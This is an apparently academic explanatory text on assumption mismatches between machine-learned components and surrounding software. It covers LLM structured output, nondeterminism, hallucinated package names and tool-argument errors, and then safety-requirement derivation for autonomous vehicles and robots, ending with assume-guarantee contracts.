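In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. If the device uses a model that improves with retraining, the manufacturer would have to either submit a new application for each version or leave the model unchanged.

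Since December 2022, US law has allowed a third course, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, it can make those changes without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

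- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, including whether they will apply to every device or differ from site to site
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests with their acceptance criteria, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of how the changes affect one another.

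The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a retrained model fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, and a change outside the plan generally needs the usual review. A hospital can therefore expect stricter control over model updates than a customer of a hosted language model gets.

Whether the plan protects the hospital from new errors depends on its criteria. If a manufacturer promises only that sensitivity and specificity will not fall, a version that fixes 70 cases and breaks 40 could pass, even if all 40 were elderly patients whose results the doctors had learned to trust. The manufacturer could close this gap by limiting negative flips, both overall and for named groups of patients, and by testing each new version against the one the hospital is using. Comparing it only with the version the FDA first authorised would miss cases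 that the first version got wrong, a later update fixed and the newest version gets wrong again. Doctors may have come to trust the model on such cases after the fix.

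## Language-model outputs consumed by software

A program that reads a language model's output can fail even when the model has not changed. Suppose a shop uses a model to turn customers' emails into refund orders, which another program then pays. The code that calls the model probably relies on the payment program being able to read the output, on the same email always producing the same order, and on a well-formed order being the correct one. Engineers can do a great deal to make the output readable, and they can make it repeatable if they accept slower processing, but nobody has a general way to guarantee correct values.

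### How constrained decoding works

Programs often exchange data as JSON, a text format that arranges values in named fields. A schema lists the fields and the values each may hold. Developers can describe the schema in the prompt, though the model may not follow it, or enforce it with constrained decoding.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding changes this step:

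1. An engine compares the text so far with the schema and works out which tokens could come next in a valid output.
2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
3. It divides each remaining probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the output is complete.

Suppose the model is filling in the currency field of the refund order, where the schema allows only USD, EUR and GBP. It assigns a probability of 0.60 to "dollars", 0.30 to USD, 0.08 to EUR and 0.02 to GBP. The engine rules out "dollars" and rescales the other three probabilities to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05.

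If the engine implements the whole schema correctly and generation finishes, the output will match the schema. But the engine checks only whether each token is permitted, not how likely the model's natural continuation is to fit the schema. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40%, and its natural continuation fits the schema 1% of the time after A and 90% after B. Fewer than 2% of the model's valid answers start with A (0.006 out of 0.366). Constrained decoding still picks A 60% of the time, then usually forces a continuation to which the model assigns a low probability. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model is about to write "89,000" but the format forbids commas, so it writes "890000", a valid number that is ten times too large.

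### When the output still does not parse

The guarantee covers only finished outputs. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through the refund order, the payment program cannot read the result, even though every token was permitted.

Refusals cause a different problem. If the model declines a request and the provider returns the refusal instead of an order, the calling code finds no amount. If the engine blocks the refusal, the model must still fill in an amount. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put programming questions to five recent models and counted responses that declined or contained no usable code. These made up 1% of responses from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 32% from GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. Some of the questions probably needed no code, but a program that always expects code would fail on those too.

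Engines also differ in how much of the schema language they support. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas and tested six engines on most of them. They recorded how often each engine accepted a schema without an error and how often the resulting output passed a separate validator. The table shows both percentages for three engines and for a model with no engine.

| Engine | Function calls: accepted / valid | 30–100 fields: accepted / valid | 100–500 fields: accepted / valid |
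|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 100 / 90 | 100 / 38 | 100 / 13 |
| Guidance | 98 / 96 | 79 / 69 | 60 / 41 |
| XGrammar | 100 / 93 | 79 / 52 | 69 / 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 / 89 | 13 / 12 | 9 / 9 |

The open-source engines ran with a small Llama model, so their figures are only loosely comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI's engine rejected most of the larger schemas, but its output nearly always complied with those it accepted. Developers discover a rejected schema the first time they run their code. An engine that accepts a schema and then ignores part of it is more dangerous, because the failure may not appear until the system is in use. In an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, XGrammar let invalid output through in 38 categories and refused to process schemas in 3, while Guidance let invalid output through in 1 and refused to process schemas in 25.

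The tests date from January 2025, and the engines have probably improved since. A caller can guard against all of these failures by checking that the output is complete and running it through a separate validator.

### The dispute over format and reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) found that requiring a format could make models much worse at reasoning. Models answered school-level maths problems in free text, in JSON of any layout, or in JSON with specified fields for the reasoning and the answer. The prompt specified the format, without constrained decoding to enforce it.

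| Model | Free text | JSON, any layout | JSON, specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Claude's result is probably weak evidence about reasoning, since 60% of its JSON answers to these problems failed to parse. GPT-3.5 had almost no parsing failures, but a separate test may explain its drop. When Tam and colleagues switched on the provider's JSON mode for a word puzzle, GPT-3.5 put the answer field before the reasoning field every time, so it answered before working anything out. On classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better.

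Geng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they tested Llama 3.1 8B with JSON that put the reasoning before the answer. The model solved 80.1% of the maths problems without constrained decoding and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on the engine. On two other reasoning tasks, it did at least as well with every engine as it did without constrained decoding.

The two studies measured different things. Tam and colleagues mostly compared a required format with free text, while Geng and colleagues compared enforcing a format with only requesting it. Two papers from 2026 support this reading. *The Format Tax*, which covers ten models and four formats, attributes most of the lost accuracy to requesting the format in the prompt and only a little to constrained decoding, and finds that the problem has largely disappeared in recent closed-weight models. *Constrained Decoding*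 reports that enforcement consistently beat no enforcement when prompts and formats matched, although reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning in free text.

Developers have little reason to avoid constrained decoding itself. If a model loses accuracy when it has to answer in JSON, they can let it reason in free text first and then convert the result. *The Format Tax* found that this recovers most of the lost accuracy. Tam and colleagues found a much smaller loss for GPT-4o mini with an enforced schema. It scored 91.7% on the maths problems with the schema and 94.6% in free text, and did slightly better with the schema on the word puzzle.

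### Why the same request gets different answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always produce the same text, but in practice the text often varies.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) traces the variation in language models' outputs to the way servers process requests in batches. The number of requests in a batch affects how the server splits up its sums, and therefore the order in which it adds. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks higher,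 and all the text after that token may then differ.

The lab sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The lab then rewrote the server's basic operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, processing 1,000 requests took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with an improved version. The lab had not put much effort into optimising the code, so the slowdown could shrink. Customers of a hosted model cannot make this change themselves.

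For the shop, variation in the model's output matters most when something goes wrong partway through a task. If the calling code times out and retries, it may receive a second, slightly different refund order and pay both. Saving the first order and reusing it takes less work than making the model repeatable. Tests that compare exact text are also unreliable because the output varies between runs, which is why Xu and Wu had to ask every question 50 times.

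### Package names that do not exist

Repeatable, well-formed output can still be wrong. Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. A command to install a package is well-formed even if the package does not exist.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package names in the samples, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. Anyone can register a new package, so an attacker can publish malware under a name that a model invented and wait for a model to recommend it.

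To see whether the errors were random, the researchers chose 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Correcting spelling would not help much, since only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one.

Churilov repeated the study with the original prompts and five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they suggested, close to the 2024 average for commercial models. All five had 104 invented names in common. About 1% of the invented names gained a real package within six months, and at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Churilov worked alone, but he checked each name against the live registries by two methods, in two rounds.

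Churilov's corrections to his own earlier results show that a validator can also rest on false assumptions. Python code can import a package under a different name from the one in the registry. For instance, programmers install PyYAML but import it as "yaml". His earlier list of shared inventions contained 26 such names, all from correct code. Such mismatches, along with outdated registry lists, had inflated every model's error rate.

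Checking that a package name exists is also a weak safeguard because, as Spracklen and colleagues point out, an attacker may already have registered it. They consider a list of trusted packages more effective, though blunt and in need of constant updating. *PackMonitor* (2026) instead monitors package names during decoding to try to eliminate invented ones. Even if this succeeds, a real package can still be malicious or wrong for the job.

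Giving a model relevant information before it answers reduces package hallucination but does not eliminate it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that the rate of invented Python packages fell from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. Some of the models were very small, which may explain the high starting rate. Three of the seven defences in the study raised the rate.

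### Wrong values in valid fields

Many language-model applications let the model call tools, such as a function that issues a refund. The model supplies the arguments, in this case an order number and an amount. If a customer returns the cheaper of two items and the model enters the price of the more expensive one, the arguments still match the schema, and the shop refunds too much.

*LIDL* (2026), a paper on locating faults in software built on language models, lists incorrect tool arguments as a recognised type of defect. It gives categories and cases but no error rate. Evidence from related tasks suggests that checking format alone is inadequate. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) scores whether extracted values are right as well as whether they fit the schema. It cites ExtractBench, a study in which frontier models had a pass rate of 4.6% on data fields from 35 PDF documents. That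 figure is second-hand and may count missing fields as failures, so it does not estimate how often tool arguments are wrong.

### Defects in 100 applications

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, studied 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a database of reference text, looking for faults at the boundary between the model and other software. They counted a failure as an integration failure only if developers could reduce it by changing how the parts interact, without retraining the model or altering outside libraries. This category is close to assumption mismatch, but it also includes ordinary programming faults such as poor memory management.

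The researchers read more than 3,000 issue reports, confirmed 320, and then searched all the applications for similar problems. They found 546 defects of 18 types, and 77% of the applications had more than three of these types.

| Defect | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Input too long for the model | 85% |
| No check on the format of the input | 83% |
| Unclear context in the prompt | 77% |
| Unnecessary output | 36% |
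| Output in an incompatible format | 26% |

The code in h2oGPT's finance module required JSON, but the model sometimes produced another notation and the program failed. Even when the JSON parsed, it could lack a field, omit a dollar sign or give the time in the wrong format.

The two most common defects concern what the software sends to the model. For example, a PDF reader passed scanned pages to a model that could not read them, and the model treated the document as empty. The developers had assumed the model accepted any PDF. Mismatches therefore occur in the model's inputs as well as its outputs.

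The percentages give the share of applications that had a defect, not how often the defect caused a failure. The applications date from May 2024, and newer models accept much longer inputs, so the 85% figure in particular is probably out of date.

### Twenty calls in a row

An application may call a model many times to complete one task. If each call succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the probability that 20 calls all succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For all 20 to succeed 99% of the time, each call would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

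A validator with one retry can improve these odds considerably, but only for failures that it detects and that a retry fixes. These figures are illustrative:

| Handling of failures | Chance that all 20 calls succeed |
|---|---|
| No check | 82% |
| Validator catches every failure; retries are independent | 99.8% |
| Validator catches half the failures; retries are independent | 90% |
| Validator catches every failure; 43% recur on retry and the rest do not | 92% |

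The 43% figure comes from invented packages that recurred in all ten runs, and other kinds of error may be more or less persistent. When errors persist, assuming they are independent underestimates how often chains succeed and overestimates how much retries help. For example, if the same 1% of tasks fail at every call and the others never fail, 99% of chains succeed, rather than the 82% expected under independence, and retrying never helps.

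Shao and colleagues gave 1,534 questions to DB-GPT, an application that turns questions into database queries, and it produced queries with syntax errors for 24% of them. Predefined rules or a retry with the error message could repair only 26.9% of those errors, which would leave more than a sixth of all questions without a working query. Some queries that run may also retrieve the wrong data, which a syntax check would not catch.

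### Contracts for model calls

A contract for a model call has preconditions, which the calling code must satisfy before it sends a request, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy before anything acts on it. These correspond to the assumptions and guarantees of an assume-guarantee contract. For the refund system, the preconditions might be that the email is readable text and short enough to leave room for a response. The postconditions might be that the output matches the schema, the order belongs to this customer, and the refund is no more than the customer paid.

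A validator checks the postconditions. If one fails, the calling code can retry a fixed number of times and then pass the case to a person. Comparing the output with the shop's records would catch a refund of 890,000 instead of 89,000, but not a refund for the wrong item in the same order.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to household robots that take spoken or written commands. Its system, SafeGate, first uses a language model to list the hazards of a command, given the surroundings and the person it concerns. SafeGate matches each hazard to a hand-written template, then applies fixed rules to authorise the command, reject it or request more information. For example, it rejects a command if nothing can prevent a severe hazard, and it requests help if a hazard has no template.

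If SafeGate authorises a command, it compiles the templates into a contract with three kinds of condition. For a robot bringing hot coffee to a child, an illustrative contract might be:

- an invariant, which must hold throughout: the cup stays upright
- a guard, which must hold before a particular action: the lid is sealed before the robot hands over the cup
- an abort condition, which stops the robot immediately: someone steps into its path.

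A planner proposes a sequence of actions, and SafeGate checks the conditions step by step before the robot moves. It uses Z3, a program that tests whether logical constraints can all be satisfied. During execution, a monitor checks the conditions again around each action and halts the robot if any condition fails.

Obi and colleagues used a synthetic benchmark of 230 commands to test the decision to authorise a command, reject it or ask for more information. The existing safety systems SELP and RoboGuard check commands against constraints but cannot ask for more information.

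| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands queried |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | – |

SafeGate combined safety with usefulness better than the alternatives, but it handled ambiguous commands poorly. It should have asked for more information about these commands, but did so for little more than a quarter of them. The benchmark contained 100 unsafe commands, so the result is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 3%. SafeGate also blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a household simulator, but that result doesn't show whether it would allow safe ones.

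These results measure the decision to authorise a command, not how well the contracts work. The researchers tested the contracts, plan checks and monitor on a real robot but reported only qualitative results, describing the invariants as a useful shield. The contracts also depend on a language model's list of hazards. SafeGate requests help when a listed hazard has no template, but if the model omits a hazard, neither the rules nor the contract covers it.

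## Deriving component requirements from system hazards

SafeGate works from a hazard, such as a hot drink spilling on a child, to a condition that a program can check. Engineers can likewise start from an accident they want to prevent and derive a property of the learned component that they can test. In the running example, nobody had derived the detector's 95% recall figure this way, so it could have been far too low or needlessly high.

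### From a stopping distance to a recall

Take the hazard that the car brakes too late for a pedestrian standing in its lane. In this illustration, the car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), its brakes act 0.5 seconds after a detection, and it then slows at 6 m/s². To stop, it needs

v·t + v² / (2a) = 6.9 + 16.1 ≈ 23 metres.

If the pedestrian becomes visible at 40 metres, the detector has to detect her while the car covers the first 17 metres, which takes about 1.2 seconds, or 12 frames at ten frames a second. If the planner brakes after a single detection, it brakes too late only when the detector misses her in all 12 frames.

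With a per-frame recall of 0.65, roughly what Herd and colleagues measured for people, the chance of 12 misses in a row is 0.35¹², or about 3 in a million, if misses are independent. It is 0.35 if a pedestrian missed once stays undetected.

The same calculation can be run backwards from the miss rate the safety team will accept. If that is 1 such pedestrian in 10,000 missed in all 12 frames, the detector needs a recall of only 54% with independent misses, but 99.99% with persistent ones. The hazard alone therefore doesn't determine the required recall, and the requirements must also state how misses depend on one another.

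The team could instead require that, of the pedestrians who come into view at 40 metres, the detector miss no more than 1 in 10,000 in all of the next 12 frames. This requirement covers the whole encounter, so it works however correlated the misses are. Showing with 95% confidence that the detector meets it takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure, and the 12 frames of one person count as one encounter. Confirming first that misses are independent would not save much effort, because a group of 1 in 10,000 people whom the detector never sees is just as hard to find.

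The derivation also depends on the road and the planner:

| Case | Frames available | Chance of braking too late, independent misses |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 3 in a million |
| Pedestrian visible only from 30 m | 5 | 1 in 190 |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 6 | 1 in 540 |
| Planner waits for three detections | 12 | 1 in 1,200 |

If misses persist, the chance is 0.35 in every row. The last row matters to anyone who maintains the system because a planner's team might start waiting for three detections to reduce false alarms. The detector's old requirement would then be too weak, even though the detector had not changed.

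### AMLAS: from system to model to data

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process for organising such derivations. It has six stages, from defining the scope of the work to testing the model inside the finished system. It takes safety requirements from the system's hazard analysis as its input, and developers turn these into requirements for the model and then for the data. The guidance's pedestrian examples show how the wording changes on the way down:

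| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Component | When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position |
| Model, performance | Detect anyone in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and place them within 5 pixels |
| Model, robustness | Do so in the defined range of lighting and whatever the person's pose |
| Data | Include images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, and by headlights and street lighting |

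Data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Accuracy includes how people label the images. For example, if the model must place pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, the labellers need a rule about which part of a person marks the position. The guidance suggests the edge nearest the road. Its example of poor balance is a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training patients were 93.6% male.

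None of the example requirements covers consecutive frames, so none limits how long a miss may last. Hawkins and colleagues do require developers to record any assumption they uncover, either in the description of the operating environment or as a further safety requirement. This would include the assumption that misses are independent. That assumption would lead to a data requirement that the test set include video in which labellers have tracked each person from frame to frame, because shuffled single images cannot show how long a miss lasts.

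Someone still has to notice the assumption. The guidance recommends checking the model's requirements by expert review or by simulating a system that meets them. A simulation could expose the gap if engineers made the simulated detector perform as badly as the requirements allow and miss several times in a row.

### SMIRK: a public safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Companies rarely publish theirs in full, so Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built a demonstrator, SMIRK, and released both its software and the safety case for its learned component (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). SMIRK performs emergency braking for pedestrians in an industry-grade simulator. It detects people with a YOLO network and checks for inputs unlike the network's training data.

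Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS and believed they were the first people other than its authors to use it comprehensively. The safety case was large even for a deliberately minimal operational design domain, with 34 pieces of evidence. They claim that this evidence is sufficient for the learned component. The claim concerns a simulated car in very limited conditions, and the same team built the system and argued for its safety. The work is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders can complete the process than that a real car with this detector would be safe.

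The researchers' lessons concern decisions that a list of requirements can easily leave out. Developers usually train several candidate networks and choose between them with a scoring formula. The whole team has to agree on that formula because it encodes trade-offs. Using synthetic images made the examples without pedestrians less convincing as evidence. The researchers tested the complete system, through to braking, because tests of the model alone miss many safety violations.

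### ISCaP: from missed frames to crashes

AMLAS tells developers to connect the model's requirements to the hazard but gives no formula for doing so. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, make a similar complaint about earlier safety cases, which might state a crash rate for the car and an accuracy for its detector without showing how one affects the other. Their template, ISCaP, fills the gap with probabilities. For each hazardous pattern of perception errors, it multiplies three upper bounds:

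crash probability ≤ exposure × misperception rate × crash rate.

Exposure is how often the dangerous situation arises, the misperception rate is how often the component then makes the relevant errors, and the crash rate is how often those errors lead to a crash. Adding up the risk from each error pattern, plus an allowance for everything else, gives a bound on the component's risk. Engineers can work top-down, treating the bound as a risk budget to divide up, or bottom-up, estimating it from test results.

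The case study uses PointPillars, a lidar detector, in a car that drives at up to 40 km/h and approaches a stopped car. Its tracker drops an object after nine missed frames in a row. In the worst case, a further five frames without braking make a crash unavoidable, so a crash requires at least 14 misses. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one frame and misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is

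Σ C(55, *l*) × *p*^*l* × (1 − *p*)^(55 − *l*), for *l* from 14 to 55.

The researchers tested the detector on recorded frames with a car ahead and used the top of a 99% confidence interval for *p*.

| Scenes | Frames tested | Missed | Upper bound on *p* | Chance of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1 in 485 |

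A hazardous run of misses occurs in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches, after weighting each kind of scene by how common it is. The study assumes one approach every 500 metres and a crash whenever there are 14 misses, which gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷.

That number is less reassuring than it looks because its unit is crashes per frame. One crash in 10,000 approaches, with approaches 500 metres apart, is one every 5,000 kilometres, or every 125 hours at 40 km/h. The true rate could be far lower because several steps are deliberately pessimistic, but this bound alone could not justify releasing a car.

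Crowded scenes account for nearly nine-tenths of the bound, although they make up only about 3.5% of the data and the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in other scenes. They contribute so much because the sample has only 67 crowded frames, too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. A team that traced the bound to its parts would see that it should collect more crowded scenes before trying to improve the network.

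The bound depends heavily on errors being independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for unusual cars, where one miss probably means that the detector will miss the car every time. If 1 stopped car in 1,000 is of this kind, the miss rate per frame rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, but hazardous runs of misses occur in at least 1 approach in 1,000, ten times the calculated limit. The template allows for this because engineers can use a different formula for each condition. Errors in rain might be independent, for example, while a car with an awkwardly reflective surface stays hard to detect. However, engineers still have to know which surfaces cause this problem.

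ISCaP also reduces the work needed after retraining. Most of the argument concerns the driving task, so developers only have to rerun the frame tests and recompute the totals. But if an update made misses last longer, the formula could be wrong even though every frame result stayed the same.

### Sharing out a risk budget

A car or robot has many parts that can cause the same accident, so engineers need to decide how much of the acceptable risk each may contribute. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) does this for an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. It begins with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts examine each data flow using guide words such as "too late", "no value" and "wrong value". A wrong value from the object detector to the path planner could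 take the vehicle too close to a pipeline. The HAZOP also lists mitigations, including acoustic guidance and a minimum reliability for classifying critical objects.

The next step is to draw a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of basic failures lead to the accident. An OR gate means that any one of the failures below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must happen. Suppose the operator accepts one unsafe approach in 10,000 inspections, and failures unrelated to perception account for a fifth of that. That leaves 8 in 100,000 for cases where the classifier is wrong AND acoustic guidance fails. If acoustic guidance fails independently in 1% of inspections, the classifier can be allowed to make a dangerous error in at most 0.8% of them. If acoustic guidance fails in 10% of the inspections where the classifier is wrong, perhaps because cluttered sites confuse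 both, that limit falls to 0.08%.

Testing a classifier against this allowance requires converting its probability of misclassification per input into a risk per inspection. Dong and colleagues measure the probability for a random input, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in operation. Their measure assumes that successive inputs are independent, but an inspection involves a long series of images, and, as in the braking example, the risk depends on how long errors last. The figure at the top of the tree is also uncertain. Dong and colleagues suggest using the safety record of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but warn that there may be little data on it.

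Allocation is attractive because it reduces testing. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver looks away. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. From these counts, the researchers estimate miss rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, and a chance of about 1 in 90,000 that at least two sensors miss together. Tests of the whole car would need some 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so analysing the sensors separately reduces the data needed a hundredfold.

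The saving comes from assuming that the sensors miss independently, which Werling and colleagues justify by the different physics of camera, lidar and radar. If the misses of each pair of sensors had a correlation of 0.1, then by the earlier formula for joint misses, the car would fail to brake at least 25 times as often as under independence. The 1,000 encounters would probably still contain no joint miss, so the error would not show up in the data. The researchers call this a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate study of dependence.

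### Requirements for a module's uncertainty

Recall is only one of the properties a consumer may need. A tracker that uses confidence scores also needs them to be reasonably well calibrated, and Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, propose a way to work out how well. They start from a limit on the whole system, such as "the cost exceeds *c* with a probability below α", and measure how the downstream modules perform at each level *l* of calibration error. The requirement is then

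Σ P(cost > *c* | *l*) × P(*l*) < α.

The first factor describes the consumer, and the second describes the component. The component's developers have to keep high values of *l* rare enough for the sum to stay below α.

The researchers applied this to a Boeing system that warns pilots of vehicles on the runway. A detector scores possible vehicles in camera images, and a tracker uses the scores to decide whether each one exists. They compared three trackers. The simplest uses the odds given by each score without correcting them, as the fusion module described earlier does. The other two use the average and spread of recent scores and were fitted to past data. The simplest tracker's performance fell most sharply as calibration error rose.

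The acceptable calibration error also depends on the consumer. Suppose two trackers each fail on 5% of tracks with well-calibrated scores, and each may fail on at most 10% of all tracks. If the simpler tracker fails on 60% of badly calibrated tracks, at most 9% of tracks may be badly calibrated. If the better tracker fails on only 20% of them, up to 33% may be. The same detector could therefore meet the requirement for one tracker and violate the requirement for the other.

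Component requirements also depend on how the system's performance is measured. In a second study, a car's planner kept farther from another vehicle when the module predicting that vehicle's path reported more uncertainty. High reported uncertainty usually improved performance measured by distance alone, but worsened overall driving quality. A requirement derived only from safety could therefore favour a predictor that reports high uncertainty too often.

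The method needs data from the actual consumer, and the runway study had only 12 landing scenarios. The resulting inequality is an estimate with no margin for sampling error. Deglurkar and colleagues leave adding that margin for future work.

### What the ISO documents ask for

ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional safety standard, covers faults, meaning departures from the specification. It is written on the assumption that the specification itself is safe. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a working detector misses a person because its performance is limited. It requires developers to identify these hazards and the conditions that trigger them, test the scenarios they know to be dangerous, and search for others. They must then change the system until the remaining risk is acceptable.

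ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving an AI system's safety requirements from sources that include the wider system's safety requirements for it, a definition of its input space, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle as addressing the interfaces of AI components, the coverage of training and test data, and monitoring in use.

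Neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 seems to supply the calculation that turns a hazard into a testable figure. Werling and colleagues write that, for Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down an acceptable risk for the vehicle into component performance but is vague about how, and that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this has already been done. They have their own framework to promote, but their criticism applies exactly to the step from a stopping distance to a limit on misses over 12 frames. A separate review, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), calls ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on machine-learning risks but concludes that current standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds both documents incomplete for language models in vehicles and lists slow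 responses among the unsolved problems.

### Hazards nobody listed

All these methods start from a list of hazards, so they produce no requirement for a hazard missing from the list. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a complete set of concrete requirements is very hard to write for an open environment. They write that when a machine takes over perception and judgement from a person, a "semantic gap" opens between what people want from the machine and what they manage to specify.

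One response is to estimate how much risk the omitted patterns carry. ISCaP reserves part of its risk budget for them, and Salay and colleagues suggest basing that part on a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% would represent unforeseen patterns. They note that this assumes data on human drivers apply to automated ones, which is doubtful. People are often killed while crossing away from junctions, so a crash catalogue could have prompted Uber's engineers to consider such pedestrians before the collision in Tempe. The engineers would have been unlikely to learn from it that their software discarded a pedestrian's path whenever it reclassified her, because human drivers do not fail in that way.

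Another reply is that the list can grow. Under ISO 21448, developers explore unfamiliar scenarios, add any dangerous ones to the known set and estimate how likely the system is to encounter more. AMLAS requires developers to carry out a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs and feed any new failure modes back into the system's hazard analysis. Methods that generate a component's assumptions automatically could also help, since they don't rely on an engineer to think of them.

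These replies reduce the problem, but estimating the remaining risk requires the extensive testing that deriving component requirements was supposed to avoid. Engineers can't divide an unknown hazard among components, so they have to test the whole vehicle. To show with 95% confidence that unforeseen hazards cause less than one crash per million kilometres, a fleet would have to drive about three million kilometres without such a crash, and repeat this after any update that might have introduced new hazards.

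## Assume-guarantee contracts and how they compose

A requirement derived from a hazard specifies what a detector must achieve. The planner's team also needs to know the conditions under which the detector will achieve it, and whether those conditions cover everything the car may meet. An assume-guarantee contract records the conditions and the requirement as a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees when A holds. The monograph *Contracts for System Design* sets out the general theory. In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, Delahaye and Caillaud (2008) link the need for such methods to changes in the car and aerospace industries, where manufacturers had handed more of the design to suppliers and increasingly found errors only when they put the parts together.

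### Satisfying a contract

The theory describes components by their behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of the quantities involved, such as the visibility, the positions of pedestrians and the detector's reports during a drive. If M is the set of behaviours a component can produce, the component satisfies its contract when

M ∩ A ⊆ G,

which means that every behaviour of the component in which the assumption holds also meets the guarantee.

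Suppose a detector's contract assumes that visibility exceeds 100 metres and guarantees that the detector will report every pedestrian up to 40 metres away within 0.3 seconds. If fog reduces visibility to 100 metres or less, any behaviour satisfies the contract, even reporting nobody. A planner that relies on the detector's reports in such fog has an assumption mismatch.

Theorists usually rewrite a contract in canonical form, which replaces G with "G or not A". The detector's guarantee becomes "it reports in time, or visibility is 100 metres or less". The same components satisfy the contract, but the formulas for combining contracts become simpler.

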